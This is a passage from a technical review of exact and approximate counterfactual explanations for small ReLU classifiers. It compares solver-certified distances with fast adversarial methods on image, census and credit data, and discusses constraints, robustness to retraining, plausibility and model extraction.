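Marro and Lombardi also report that the error was below 1/255 (about 0.0039), the smallest step in an 8-bit image, 79.8 per cent of the time on MNIST and 98.4 per cent on CIFAR10. The CIFAR10 figure makes the attacks look more accurate than they are, because the true distances only go up to about 0.03 in the CIFAR10 network whose distances the paper plots. If an image's true distance were 0.003, an answer twice as far away would pass this test.

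The errors were very regular. A straight line fitted to the attacks' distances and the true ones had an average R-squared of 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR10 (1 is a perfect fit). Marro and Lombardi suggest using such a line to correct the overestimate. That makes sense for estimating an average, but a corrected distance is no longer an upper bound. If the attacks have found the closest image, dividing by 1.04 gives a distance about 4 per cent below the minimum, at which no counterfactual exists. Marro and Lombardi also fitted quantiles, which they think may be more reliable, but any such correction depends on new images behaving like the ones used to fit it.

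A well-chosen smaller group of attacks can do nearly as well. Dropping random noise and the one-step gradient attack changed the average R-squared by about 0.001 or less. A group of three (Brendel and Bethge, Carlini and Wagner, and an iterative gradient attack) reached 0.988 on MNIST, but only 0.935 on CIFAR10 with the compute-heavy settings.

The results come from small networks, and the normally trained CIFAR10 networks classified only 48 to 56 per cent of test images correctly. Marro and Lombardi left out the cases in which MIPVerify had not proved its answer optimal, on average 11.95 per cent for MNIST and 16.30 per cent for CIFAR10.

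The UG100 dataset contains the adversarial examples found by MIPVerify and by the seven attacks, and is available with the code and trained models. Someone with a new attack can run it on the same images and networks and compare its distances with the optimum and with those of the existing attacks, without repeating the 45,000 core-hours of computation. The dataset can also be used to study which images make attacks go wrong. It is of little help with other distances or with tabular data that has constraints.

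### Exact distances on census and loan data (2024)

Villani and colleagues compared PICE with several fast methods on networks with three layers of seven units, using up to 1,000 refused applicants per dataset. They ignored the difference between categories and continuous features when computing L2 distances. These are the results on the Adult income data:

| Method | Valid answers | Mean L2 distance of valid answers | Time per query |
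|---|---|---|---|
| PICE | 100% | 0.064 | 63.5 s |
| FAB | 11.2% | 0.128 | 0.0007 s |
| Carlini and Wagner | 87.8% | 0.335 | 0.19 s |
| PICE, sampling variant | 100% | 0.507 | 0.71 s |
| Wachter and colleagues | 100% | 0.687 | 0.28 s |
| PGD | 88.8% | 2.630 | 0.0002 s |

Wachter and colleagues' penalty method and PICE both answered every query, so their averages are directly comparable. The penalty method's distances averaged 10.7 times the minimum on Adult and 6.0 times on Lending Club.

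The other comparisons need more care because each method's average covers only the queries for which it gave a valid answer. If PICE's distances average 0.064 over all queries, they can average at most 0.064 / 0.878 ≈ 0.073 over the 87.8 per cent that Carlini and Wagner's method answered, since no distance is negative. That method's average was therefore at least 4.6 times the minimum on those queries. The same calculation for FAB gives an upper limit of 0.064 / 0.112 ≈ 0.57, well above FAB's average of 0.128, so the table doesn't rule out that every valid answer from FAB was optimal.

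Villani and colleagues also measured how close each answer's class probabilities were to an even split, which helps to identify the type of error. Carlini and Wagner's answers were within 0.0000001 of an even split on average, so they were on the decision boundary but not at its closest point. PGD's answers averaged 0.45 out of a possible 0.71, so they were far beyond the boundary, and bisection would have brought them much closer. This version of PGD was also designed for L-infinity distance, so it did not optimise for L2 distance.

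PICE's advantage was smaller in a second comparison, in which Villani and colleagues converted each answer to permitted categories and used a distance that adds 1 for every category changed. On Adult, PICE's average distance was 6.76 and the penalty method's was 7.01, a difference of under 4 per cent. PICE's guarantee does not apply here, because PICE had minimised a different distance before the conversion. The conversion rule picks whichever category increased most, however slightly, so it probably changed many categories that could have stayed the same.

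The error can also depend heavily on the dataset. The counterfactuals from PICE's sampling variant were, on average, eight times the minimum distance away on Adult and 312 times on Lending Club.

### Ten methods with constraints (2026)

The most recent comparison, by Pal and colleagues, is also the closest to real use, because it counts an answer only if it satisfies the constraints in C. They trained networks 64 units wide and 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers deep on four datasets: Adult, COMPAS (reoffending), HELOC (home-equity credit) and GMC ("Give Me Some Credit", loan delinquency). They trained each network design three times per dataset and used 50 people per trained network and three distances, which gave each method 9,000 queries, with 60 seconds for each.

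They ran the two MIP versions from *Scaling Guarantees* only at depths 2, 4 and 8, which is 5,400 queries. At least one of the two certified an optimum for 3,448 of them, or 63.9 per cent. DASH returned a valid answer to every certified query, and 82.7 per cent of its answers were within 1 per cent of the optimum. The table gives the share of certified queries on which each method's answer was valid and within 5 per cent of the optimum:

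| Method | L1 (1,071 queries) | L2 (1,022 queries) | L-infinity (1,355 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 99.0% | 95.9% | 92.3% |
| Wachter and colleagues | 76.8% | 52.5% | 12.4% |
| PGD with bisection | 30.7% | 43.6% | 54.8% |
| FAB | 39.6% | 12.4% | 24.8% |
| FMN | 29.8% | 1.8% | 46.1% |
| NICE | 21.3% | 20.4% | 9.8% |
| Growing Spheres | 18.6% | 11.0% | 2.8% |
| DeepFool | 21.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
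| DiCE | 5.7% | 5.0% | 8.5% |
| Greedy (one feature at a time) | 6.3% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

At worst, DASH's distances were 15 per cent above the certified optimum under L1, 16 per cent under L2 and 62 per cent under L-infinity. Other methods sometimes returned distances thousands of times the optimum, mostly because the optimum was tiny. On such queries, even the certified distance is slightly uncertain. Some valid points were up to 0.0006 closer than the certified optimum, because the solver stopped once its bounds were within 0.0001 of each other and also had numerical tolerances.

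FAB scored low because it ignores some of the constraints, and so returned valid answers to only 890 certified queries. About 887 of those answers were within 5 per cent of the optimum.

The paper's best-known figure, that DASH came within 5 per cent in 94.6 per cent of cases, uses a different reference. Across all 9,000 queries, it compares each answer with the nearest valid one found by any of the ten fast methods, including DASH. PGD with bisection came second with 41.1 per cent. This ranks the methods fairly, but if all ten missed the closest counterfactual on a query, the method with the smallest error still got a perfect score.

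By the same measure, other methods beat DASH on two larger problems. One is PBMC3k, a dataset of gene activity in blood cells with 50 inputs and no categories, where the network had eight layers of 128 units. PGD with bisection was within 5 per cent of the best known answer on every query under L2 and L-infinity. The GPU version of DASH was that close on 76.0 per cent of queries under L2 and 87.3 per cent under L-infinity, and the CPU version on 69.3 and 76.0 per cent. Under L1, DASH did best, with 72.0 per cent on the GPU and 70.7 per cent on the CPU, and Growing Spheres was next with 28.7 per cent.

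The other problem was to turn handwritten 3s into 8s, with 784 pixels and no constraints except the pixel range. FAB was within 5 per cent of the best known answer on 97 to 99 per cent of queries, depending on the distance measure, while DASH (on the CPU) was that close on 45 to 61 per cent. Under L1, the median time was 0.17 seconds for FAB and 62 seconds for DASH.

### Why the image results look better

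FAB's results are a good place to start, because Pal and colleagues ran the same implementation on images and on tables. It did almost perfectly on the images, but only 33 per cent of its answers on the tabular data were valid. Constraints explain most of the difference. The certified L-infinity results show the same pattern across the four tabular datasets:

| Dataset | Inputs | Categorical features | DASH within 5% | PGD within 5% |
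|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 108 | 8 | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| COMPAS | 13 | 3 | 95.1% | 0.3% |
| GMC | 10 | 0 | 82.3% | 98.3% |
| HELOC | 23 | 0 | 96.1% | 99.7% |

Under L-infinity, PGD's distances were almost always close to the exact ones on the two datasets without categories and almost never on the two with them. PGD spreads a small change over all the inputs, including the 0/1 inputs that represent categories. Rounding these back to a permitted category can undo the change of decision. The repair step that Pal and colleagues added may then switch a category to change the decision again, which makes the distance 1. At depth 8 on Adult, PGD's median distance was 1, compared with 0.29 for DASH. Under L1, where each of PGD's steps changes a single input, all 187 of its certified answers on Adult were within 5 per cent of the exact distance.

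The image results also benefit from pooling, because Marro and Lombardi kept the best of seven answers, whereas Pal and colleagues scored each method separately. If we used PGD on GMC and HELOC, and DASH on Adult and COMPAS, 98.1 per cent of the certified L-infinity answers would be within 5 per cent of the optimum, compared with 92.3 per cent for DASH alone. Running both methods on every query and keeping the nearer valid answer would do at least as well.

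A method's error also depends on the distance used, and no distance is easiest for every method. PGD and FMN did best under L-infinity, while DASH and Wachter and colleagues' method did best under L1. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner's attack had a smaller error under L1 than under L-infinity on the adversarially trained digit classifier. Marro and Lombardi used only L-infinity, the distance for which several of the seven attacks they tested were designed.

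The same method can perform very differently in different studies. Carlini and Wagner's attack was within about 12 per cent of the optimum on average when Carlini helped to run it on a 72-unit network, but at least 4.6 times too far away in Villani and colleagues' test on a 21-unit network. FAB varied even more. It changed the decision on at least 90 per cent of the queries in every tabular dataset that Pal and colleagues tested. In a test by Villani and colleagues, it was valid 11.2 per cent of the time, and because that test imposed no constraints, FAB must have left most decisions unchanged. Villani and colleagues used published software libraries, while Pal and colleagues wrote their own version. The settings or the software seem more likely to have caused the failures than an inability of FAB to cross the boundary of such a small network.

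### The queries that solvers could not finish

All these errors were measured on queries that an exact method could finish. These queries are not typical, because solvers finish most easily when the decision boundary is close and few ReLU units can switch between active and inactive.

The 2017 results show how strong this selection can be. For the ordinary network under L-infinity, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 on the 38 finished searches and 0.063 on all 90, which implies a mean of about 0.078 on the 52 unfinished ones. Under L1, the mean distance was 7.95 on the unfinished searches, four times the mean on the finished ones. The mean distance was also larger on the unfinished searches for the adversarially trained network.

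The selection is stronger still in the deeper networks that Pal and colleagues tested. At depth 8 on HELOC, MIP-EXP returned a valid answer for only 7 per cent of the L1 queries, at a median distance of 0.032. DASH answered all of them, at a median of 0.436. MIP-EXP also certified far fewer answers as depth increased:

| Depth | Certified, L1 | Certified, L2 | Certified, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
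| 2 | 94.5% | 82.0% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 46.8% | 48.7% | 66.5% |
| 8 | 31.5% | 31.5% | 45.0% |

The datasets are also unevenly represented among the certified queries. The two MIP versions together certified 92 per cent of the queries on GMC, where only five features can change, but 48 per cent on Adult and 45 per cent on HELOC. As a result, GMC accounts for 36 per cent of the certified queries but only a quarter of those attempted.

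Fast searches probably do worse on the unfinished queries, because they have more linear regions in which to go wrong when the boundary is farther away, but this is a guess. However, percentage errors can also be larger when the distance is short. In the six L1 searches from 2017, the certified distances were on average 35 per cent lower than the attack's, although the mean distance was only 11 per cent lower.

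We can calculate how much the missing queries could matter. If the attacks in Marro and Lombardi's test had an average error of 20 per cent on the omitted CIFAR10 cases, the overall average would be about 5.1 per cent instead of 2.21. The range is much wider for DASH. About 3,291 of the 5,400 queries given to the solvers (61 per cent) have an answer that is certainly within 5 per cent of the optimum, but the true share could be as high as 97 per cent, depending on the uncertified queries. The 3,600 queries at depths 16 and 32 have no certified distances.

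Solver runs that don't finish can still show that some approximate distances are too large. On HELOC under L1, MIP-OBJ found a counterfactual more than 0.001 closer than DASH's on 73 queries. DASH was that far from the optimum on only 46 certified HELOC queries, so on at least 27 or so of the 73, MIP-OBJ improved on DASH's answer without certifying its own.

The lower bounds from those runs would be even more useful, because they would narrow the range of 61 to 97 per cent without any further solving. Each query on which DASH's distance is at most 1.05 times the solver's lower bound would count as a success.

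## When the closest point is the wrong explanation

In the two-unit loan example, the closest counterfactual raises income to 0.135 and savings to 0.811. A solver can certify that no smaller change leads to approval, but the answer may still be useless to the applicant. The applicant may be unable to increase savings, the bank may retrain its network before the applicant reapplies, or the bank's records may contain no one with similar income and savings. Addressing each problem requires another constraint on the search, which may increase the distance, the computation time or both.

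### Changes that a person can make

Constraints on what the applicant can do are the easiest to add to a MIP. In this table, each b is an extra 0/1 variable:

| Requirement | Constraint | Extra 0/1 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Feature j cannot change | x_j = x0_j | none |
| Feature j can only rise | x_j ≥ x0_j | none |
| A doctorate takes at least four years | age ≥ original age + 4 × doctorate | none |
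| At most s features change | −M b_j ≤ x_j − x0_j ≤ M b_j, and the b_j add up to at most s | one per feature |

*Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (Jiang, Lan and colleagues, 2023) gives the doctorate rule as an example. The rule applies to someone who does not yet have a doctorate. The limit on the number of changes comes from Tsiourvas and colleagues. M must be at least as large as any permitted change.

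Fixing a feature usually speeds up the solver because there is less space to search. Limiting the number of features that can change increases the distance somewhat. When Tsiourvas and colleagues searched regions containing approved applicants from the FICO credit data, the counterfactuals for their smallest network changed 16.5 features on average. A limit of two changes raised the mean L2 distance from 0.52 to 0.63, which seems worthwhile for anyone who has to act on the advice. In the loan example, a limit of one change raises the distance only from 0.822 to 0.833.

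Even under all these constraints, features can change independently of one another. A higher income would probably raise savings too, but Artelt and colleagues point out that accounting for such effects requires a causal model, which is often unknown.

### How scaling picks the answer

Under L1 distance, the applicant can get approval by raising savings by 0.833 or income by 2. Raising savings is the closer option only if a unit of savings is weighted as less than 2 / 0.833 = 2.4 units of income. Above that weight, the closest counterfactual jumps to (2, 0), although the network has not changed.

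A common convention divides each feature by its range in the data. Suppose income spans 10 units and savings span 4. Raising savings by 0.833 is then a distance of 0.833 / 4 = 0.208, and raising income by 2 is a distance of 2 / 10 = 0.2, so the advice is to earn more. If one new customer widens the range of savings to 5, the savings distance falls to 0.167 and the advice changes to saving more, even though both explanations are certified optima.

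Categorical features also distort the distance. Changing a job category switches one 0/1 input off and another on, which counts as 2 under L1, √2 under L2 and 1 under L-infinity. Under L1 with range scaling, changing jobs therefore counts as much as moving two numerical features across their entire ranges. Halving the weight of the category inputs reduces this distance to 1, but whether 1 is right depends on how hard it is to change jobs. Artelt and colleagues say that the distance measure has to suit the application and that choosing it may need expert knowledge, while many toolboxes default to a standard norm.

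### Retraining and noise

The closest point normally lies on the decision boundary, so a small change to the network or the input can reverse the decision. If retraining moves the constant in the loan network from −1.5 to −1.51, the output at (0.135, 0.811) drops to −0.01 and the bank refuses the applicant again. On a flat piece of the boundary, small random errors in carrying out the advice lead to refusal about half the time if they are equally likely in opposite directions.

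Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, measured how often retraining undoes a counterfactual. They trained a network, computed counterfactuals for it, and trained 100 more networks that differed only in their random seed. In a second experiment, they left out one training example for each of the 100 networks. This change alone undid between 27 and 64 per cent of the decisions on counterfactuals from an L2 search, depending on the dataset. The worst result for any method was 94 per cent, on a dataset about seizures.

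Going further past the boundary than necessary always adds margin for a linear classifier, but a network may have another boundary ahead. Suppose a network approves only values between 1 and 2, with f(x) = 0.5 − |x − 1.5|, and the applicant is at 0. The point 1.9 is almost twice as far away as the closest counterfactual, but it is only 0.1 from the upper boundary. The safest point is 1.5, midway between the two boundaries. Black and colleagues prove that networks with one hidden layer can have this problem whenever the boundary has two different pieces that the input projects onto. In their experiments, distance explained between 1 and 17 per cent of the variation in how often retraining undid a counterfactual.

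They also prove a bound on how much the network's average gradient near a point can change when retraining alters only the last layer. The bound is smaller where the earlier layers respond less steeply to the input. It doesn't directly limit how often decisions change, but it suggests looking for points where the network is confident and its slope is gentle. Their method, Stable Neighbor Search (SNS), starts from a known counterfactual. It searches nearby for the point with the highest approval probability, averaged along the straight line from the all-zero input to that point. These are the results with new random seeds:

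| Dataset | Undone, L2 search | Undone, with SNS | Mean L2 distance, L2 search | Mean L2 distance, with SNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 56% | 6% | 4.49 | 6.23 |
| Seizure | 77% | 13% | 8.23 | 9.60 |
| Cardiotocography | 49% | 0% | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Warfarin dosing | 30% | 0% | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| HELOC | 61% | 0% | 0.11 | 1.71 |
| Taiwanese credit | 72% | 4% | 2.65 | 4.68 |

SNS increased the mean distance least on the seizure data, by 17 per cent, and most on HELOC, where it grew to more than 15 times the original. These figures do not measure how much distance stability adds to the true minimum, because the L2 search was a heuristic. On German Credit, a PGD search found counterfactuals at a mean distance of 1.02, less than a quarter of the L2 search's 4.49.

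### Requiring approval from every nearby network

Jiang and colleagues put robustness into the optimisation itself. Their method, PROPLACE, looks for the closest point that every network in a set would approve, where the set contains all networks whose weights and constants each differ from the original by at most δ. It alternates between two problems:

1. Find the closest point that all the networks collected so far approve, starting with the original network alone.
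2. Find the network in the set that gives this point the lowest output. If that output is below the threshold, add the network to the collection and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

With δ = 0.01 in the loan example, step 1 first returns the usual closest point, (0.135, 0.811). The worst network for this point has every weight and constant lowered by 0.01, and its output is −0.092. The closest point that both networks approve is (0.130, 0.843), at distance 0.853. The same network is the worst for this new point, and its output there is 0, so the search stops. Protection against all these changes adds less than 4 per cent to the distance. A margin of 0.1 would also have been enough here, at distance 0.855, but finding that out requires solving step 2.

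Each round adds another copy of the network to the MIP in step 1, with its own 0/1 variables. Jiang and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is at most

(2RL/t + 1)ᵈ

where R is the radius of a ball containing the permitted inputs, L the steepest slope, t a small tolerance and d the number of features. For R = 1, L = 3, t = 0.01 and 20 features, this is about 4 × 10⁵⁵. The bound proves that the search ends but is useless for predicting when. (Their printed program for step 2 maximises the output where it should minimise it. From the second hidden layer on, it also multiplies variable weights by variable unit outputs, so it isn't linear as written. Unit outputs are never negative, which makes it possible to replace those products with linear bounds.)

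Step 2 is easy with one hidden layer, because each unit has its own weights and so its worst case can be found separately. In deeper networks, the units of one layer share the outputs of the layer before. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probabilistically Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* that deciding whether any network in such a set rejects a given counterfactual is NP-complete. Their reduction from 3-SAT resembles the earlier ones, except that the input stays fixed and the choice of weights within their intervals encodes the true/false assignment. One rejecting network is a short proof that a counterfactual is fragile, but a proof that it is robust may have to be very long. Interval arithmetic over the weights quickly gives a lower bound on the output. If that bound is at least 0, the counterfactual is robust; otherwise the check is inconclusive.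 Marzari and colleagues instead sample networks from the set, which gives a guarantee with a stated probability.

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, which tested 50 people from each of four datasets, all of PROPLACE's counterfactuals kept their decision in all 20 retrained networks. For Wachter and colleagues' penalty method, the share of counterfactuals that kept their decision ranged from 49 to 89 per cent across the datasets. The penalty method's counterfactuals were also further from the applicants on three of the four datasets, so some were distant and still lost their decision after retraining.

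The perfect score is encouraging, but it does not follow from the guarantee, because retraining from a new random seed can change individual weights by far more than δ. Two hidden units may swap roles, for example, which changes many weights but no decisions. Marzari and colleagues also consider changes in which the weights may move freely but the outputs stay the same on average and vary little on real data. They show that a guarantee for such changes does not imply one for bounded changes in the weights.

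### Resemblance to real cases

A counterfactual can be achievable and robust but still not resemble any real person. Tsiourvas and colleagues address this with the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its k nearest neighbours. A score well above 1 marks an outlier.

For k = 1, requiring a score of at most 1 means that the counterfactual must be no further from the nearest person on file than that person is from their own nearest neighbour. Suppose the nearest person to the loan applicant's counterfactual is at (0.5, 1.2), 0.533 away, and that person's nearest neighbour is only 0.4 away. The counterfactual then fails. If no other records are nearby, the closest point that passes is (0.346, 0.831), which is 0.9 from the applicant. This is 9 per cent further than the original counterfactual, and the point is no longer on the decision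 boundary, because the output there is 0.165.

Tsiourvas and colleagues prove that mixed-integer constraints can express the outlier limit exactly, with linear constraints for L1 and L-infinity and quadratic ones for L2. For n data points, the constraints add n(k + 1) 0/1 variables, or n when k = 1. A dataset of 10,000 people adds 10,000 variables for k = 1 and 60,000 for k = 5, which can easily exceed the number of units in the network.

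The constraint was practical when combined with the search of regions that contain approved people. On the Adult data, with 50 units per layer, it raised the mean L2 distance from 0.36 to 0.44 and the mean time from 0.66 to 0.75 seconds. The number of outliers fell from seven to four (35 to 20 per cent), though there were only 20 applicants. Some outliers remained because the final test used a software library's default settings instead of k = 1. The other two datasets had no outliers to remove.

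The plausibility constraint may often make no difference. The unrestricted and plausible variants of PICE, described earlier, gave the same average distances on two datasets. But that version of plausibility requires only that the linear region contain data. In the loan network, the region where both units are active is unbounded, so one person in it is weak evidence that a point far from that person is plausible.

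Requiring a counterfactual to be plausible can make it harder to find. For a single linear classifier, a closest counterfactual is normally easy to find. But Artelt and colleagues list a result by Amir and colleagues (2024) that the problem becomes NP-complete if a ReLU network is used to determine which inputs are plausible.

### What the answer gives away

An exact L2 counterfactual reveals more than one point of the boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the line from the input to its closest counterfactual meets a smooth boundary at a right angle. The applicant who moves from (0, 0) to (0.135, 0.811) can therefore work out that the nearby boundary is

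0.135 x1 + 0.811 x2 = 0.676

and that someone with an income of 1 needs savings of only 0.667. The L1 answer, (0, 0.833), gives away a point on the boundary but not its slope. The right angle can also fail in L2 if the answer lies at a corner of the boundary or against a constraint.

Someone who collects enough answers can rebuild the classifier. For a linear one, a single L2 counterfactual is enough if the bank explains approvals as well as refusals. For ReLU networks, Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each. If it passes through k cells, then n random queries recover all of its pieces with probability at least

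1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ

Each cell has a volume of inputs whose closest counterfactual lies in it, and v is the smallest of these volumes. With k = 100 and v = 0.01, 757 queries give a probability of 95 per cent. With k = 10,000 and v = 0.000001, the same guarantee takes about 12 million queries. Real networks with many features are likely to be nearer the second case, but a copy can be useful even when it is far from perfect.

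With 400 queries, Dissanayake and Dutta's method trained copies that agreed with the original network on 94 to 99 per cent of test cases across four datasets. An earlier method, which treated the counterfactuals as ordinary approved applicants, reached 89 to 92 per cent. The newer method relies on counterfactuals lying close to the boundary, but the counterfactuals need not be the closest ones. On HELOC, with 200 queries, agreement was 96 per cent both with counterfactuals from an L2 search and when the bank returned the nearest approved person on file. Counterfactuals designed to survive retraining gave 95 per cent. Of the alternatives, only generating realistic points with a second neural network reduced agreement much, to 82 per cent. Returning counterfactuals that are not the closest is therefore poor protection against copying, and limiting the number of queries looks more promising.

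### Whether to look for the closest point at all

Artelt and colleagues propose looking for a counterfactual "with reasonable properties" instead of the closest one. They argue that the closest counterfactual is hard to compute and, by their inapproximability theorem, hard to approximate. They also argue that heuristics that stop at local minima still often produce useful explanations. Some applications may need exact answers, they add, and some types of classifier may be unsuitable for those applications.

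Hardness is the weaker argument against using the closest counterfactual, because a bank with a small network can run the solver and see whether it finishes. Doubt about its usefulness is a better reason, but that depends on who is using the explanation. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) lists a study that, according to its title, found better learning from closest than from plausible counterfactuals, though in "an abstract setting".

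For an applicant, the excess distance is effort. Advice to raise income by 2 is valid, and nothing in it reveals that raising savings by 0.833 would have been enough. Exactness also makes explanations reproducible. A search with random starting points may give two identical applicants different targets, whereas the minimal distance depends only on the network, the distance measure, the constraints and the margin. Another solver can check it. (If several points tie, the bank still needs a rule for choosing between them.)

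Some claims also need proof that no smaller change would alter the decision. An applicant who narrowly missed approval and one who missed by a lot may both be approved at the same higher income, so a valid counterfactual alone doesn't distinguish them. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes this point more generally. A closest counterfactual at distance r rules out every classifier whose decision changes closer than r to the input. Without the guarantee that it is the closest, a counterfactual only gives the decision at one more point, and a sufficiently flexible class of models can fit that point and still make almost any decisions elsewhere.

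These arguments do not all require a certified optimum. If the upper bound is at most 1.05 times the lower bound, the applicant makes at most 5 per cent more effort than necessary, and the lower bound proves that no much smaller change would work. Exactness is also compatible with reasonable properties. PROPLACE minimises distance among points that are robust and lie between the applicant and real approved people, so it is better to settle the constraints first and then decide how much proof is worth computing.

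### Minimal sets of features

Ignatiev and colleagues define an explanation without using distance. It starts with a set of features that can change the decision while the rest stay fixed. No feature can be dropped from this set. The explanation also gives new values for those features and a list, called the support, of other features that must keep their original values. The remaining features are free, meaning that the new decision holds whatever their values.

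The method starts with every feature in the set. For each feature in turn, it asks a solver whether the decision can still change if that feature also keeps its original value. If it can, the method removes the feature from the set. A second pass tests which of the features outside the set can be free. With 20 features and a final set of two, this takes 20 + 18 = 38 solver calls. Each call is a yes/no question with no distance to minimise, although it can still be hard for a large network.

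In the loan example, suppose both features can range from −2 to 5. If the solver tests income first, it finds that changing savings alone can lead to approval, so it removes income from the set and keeps savings. With savings at 0.9, the output is 0.2 at the applicant's income but would fall to −0.3 if income fell to −1, so income has to be in the support. With savings at 1, the output is at least 0 for every income, so income can be left out. Raising savings from 0.833 to 1 therefore gives a guarantee that covers applicants at any income in the range.

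Testing savings first would have left income in the set instead. Both sets are minimal because no feature can be dropped from either, and rescaling the features would not change that. But a minimal set need not be the smallest one. In tests on ReLU networks, DiCE changed fewer features than Ignatiev and colleagues' method on about 20 per cent of the queries.

They avoid distance partly because the philosophical account of counterfactuals refers to all the closest worlds, not just one, and there can be exponentially or even infinitely many. When they tried to list all the closest cases for tree-based classifiers, measuring distance as the number of features changed, 428 of 3,755 runs hit a five-minute limit. One completed run found 17,697 closest cases. The minimal-set method finished every time, in 2.1 seconds on average.

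On ReLU networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, it also finished all 3,755 queries, with a mean time of 0.31 seconds and a median of 0.076. The median set had a single feature. These networks are small. The comparison also did not include a MIP that looks for one closest point, so the results don't show how much time the method saves by ignoring distance. The guarantees were narrower than in the loan example. On average, only 17 per cent of the features were free, or 22 per cent after an extra step that chose new values further from the boundary.

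A minimal set identifies which features to change but not the smallest change that works, so the solver's first answer for savings could be 5 as easily as 0.9. Ignatiev and colleagues note that solving one more MIP can minimise the change within the chosen set. If savings is the only feature in the set, the answer is again 0.833.
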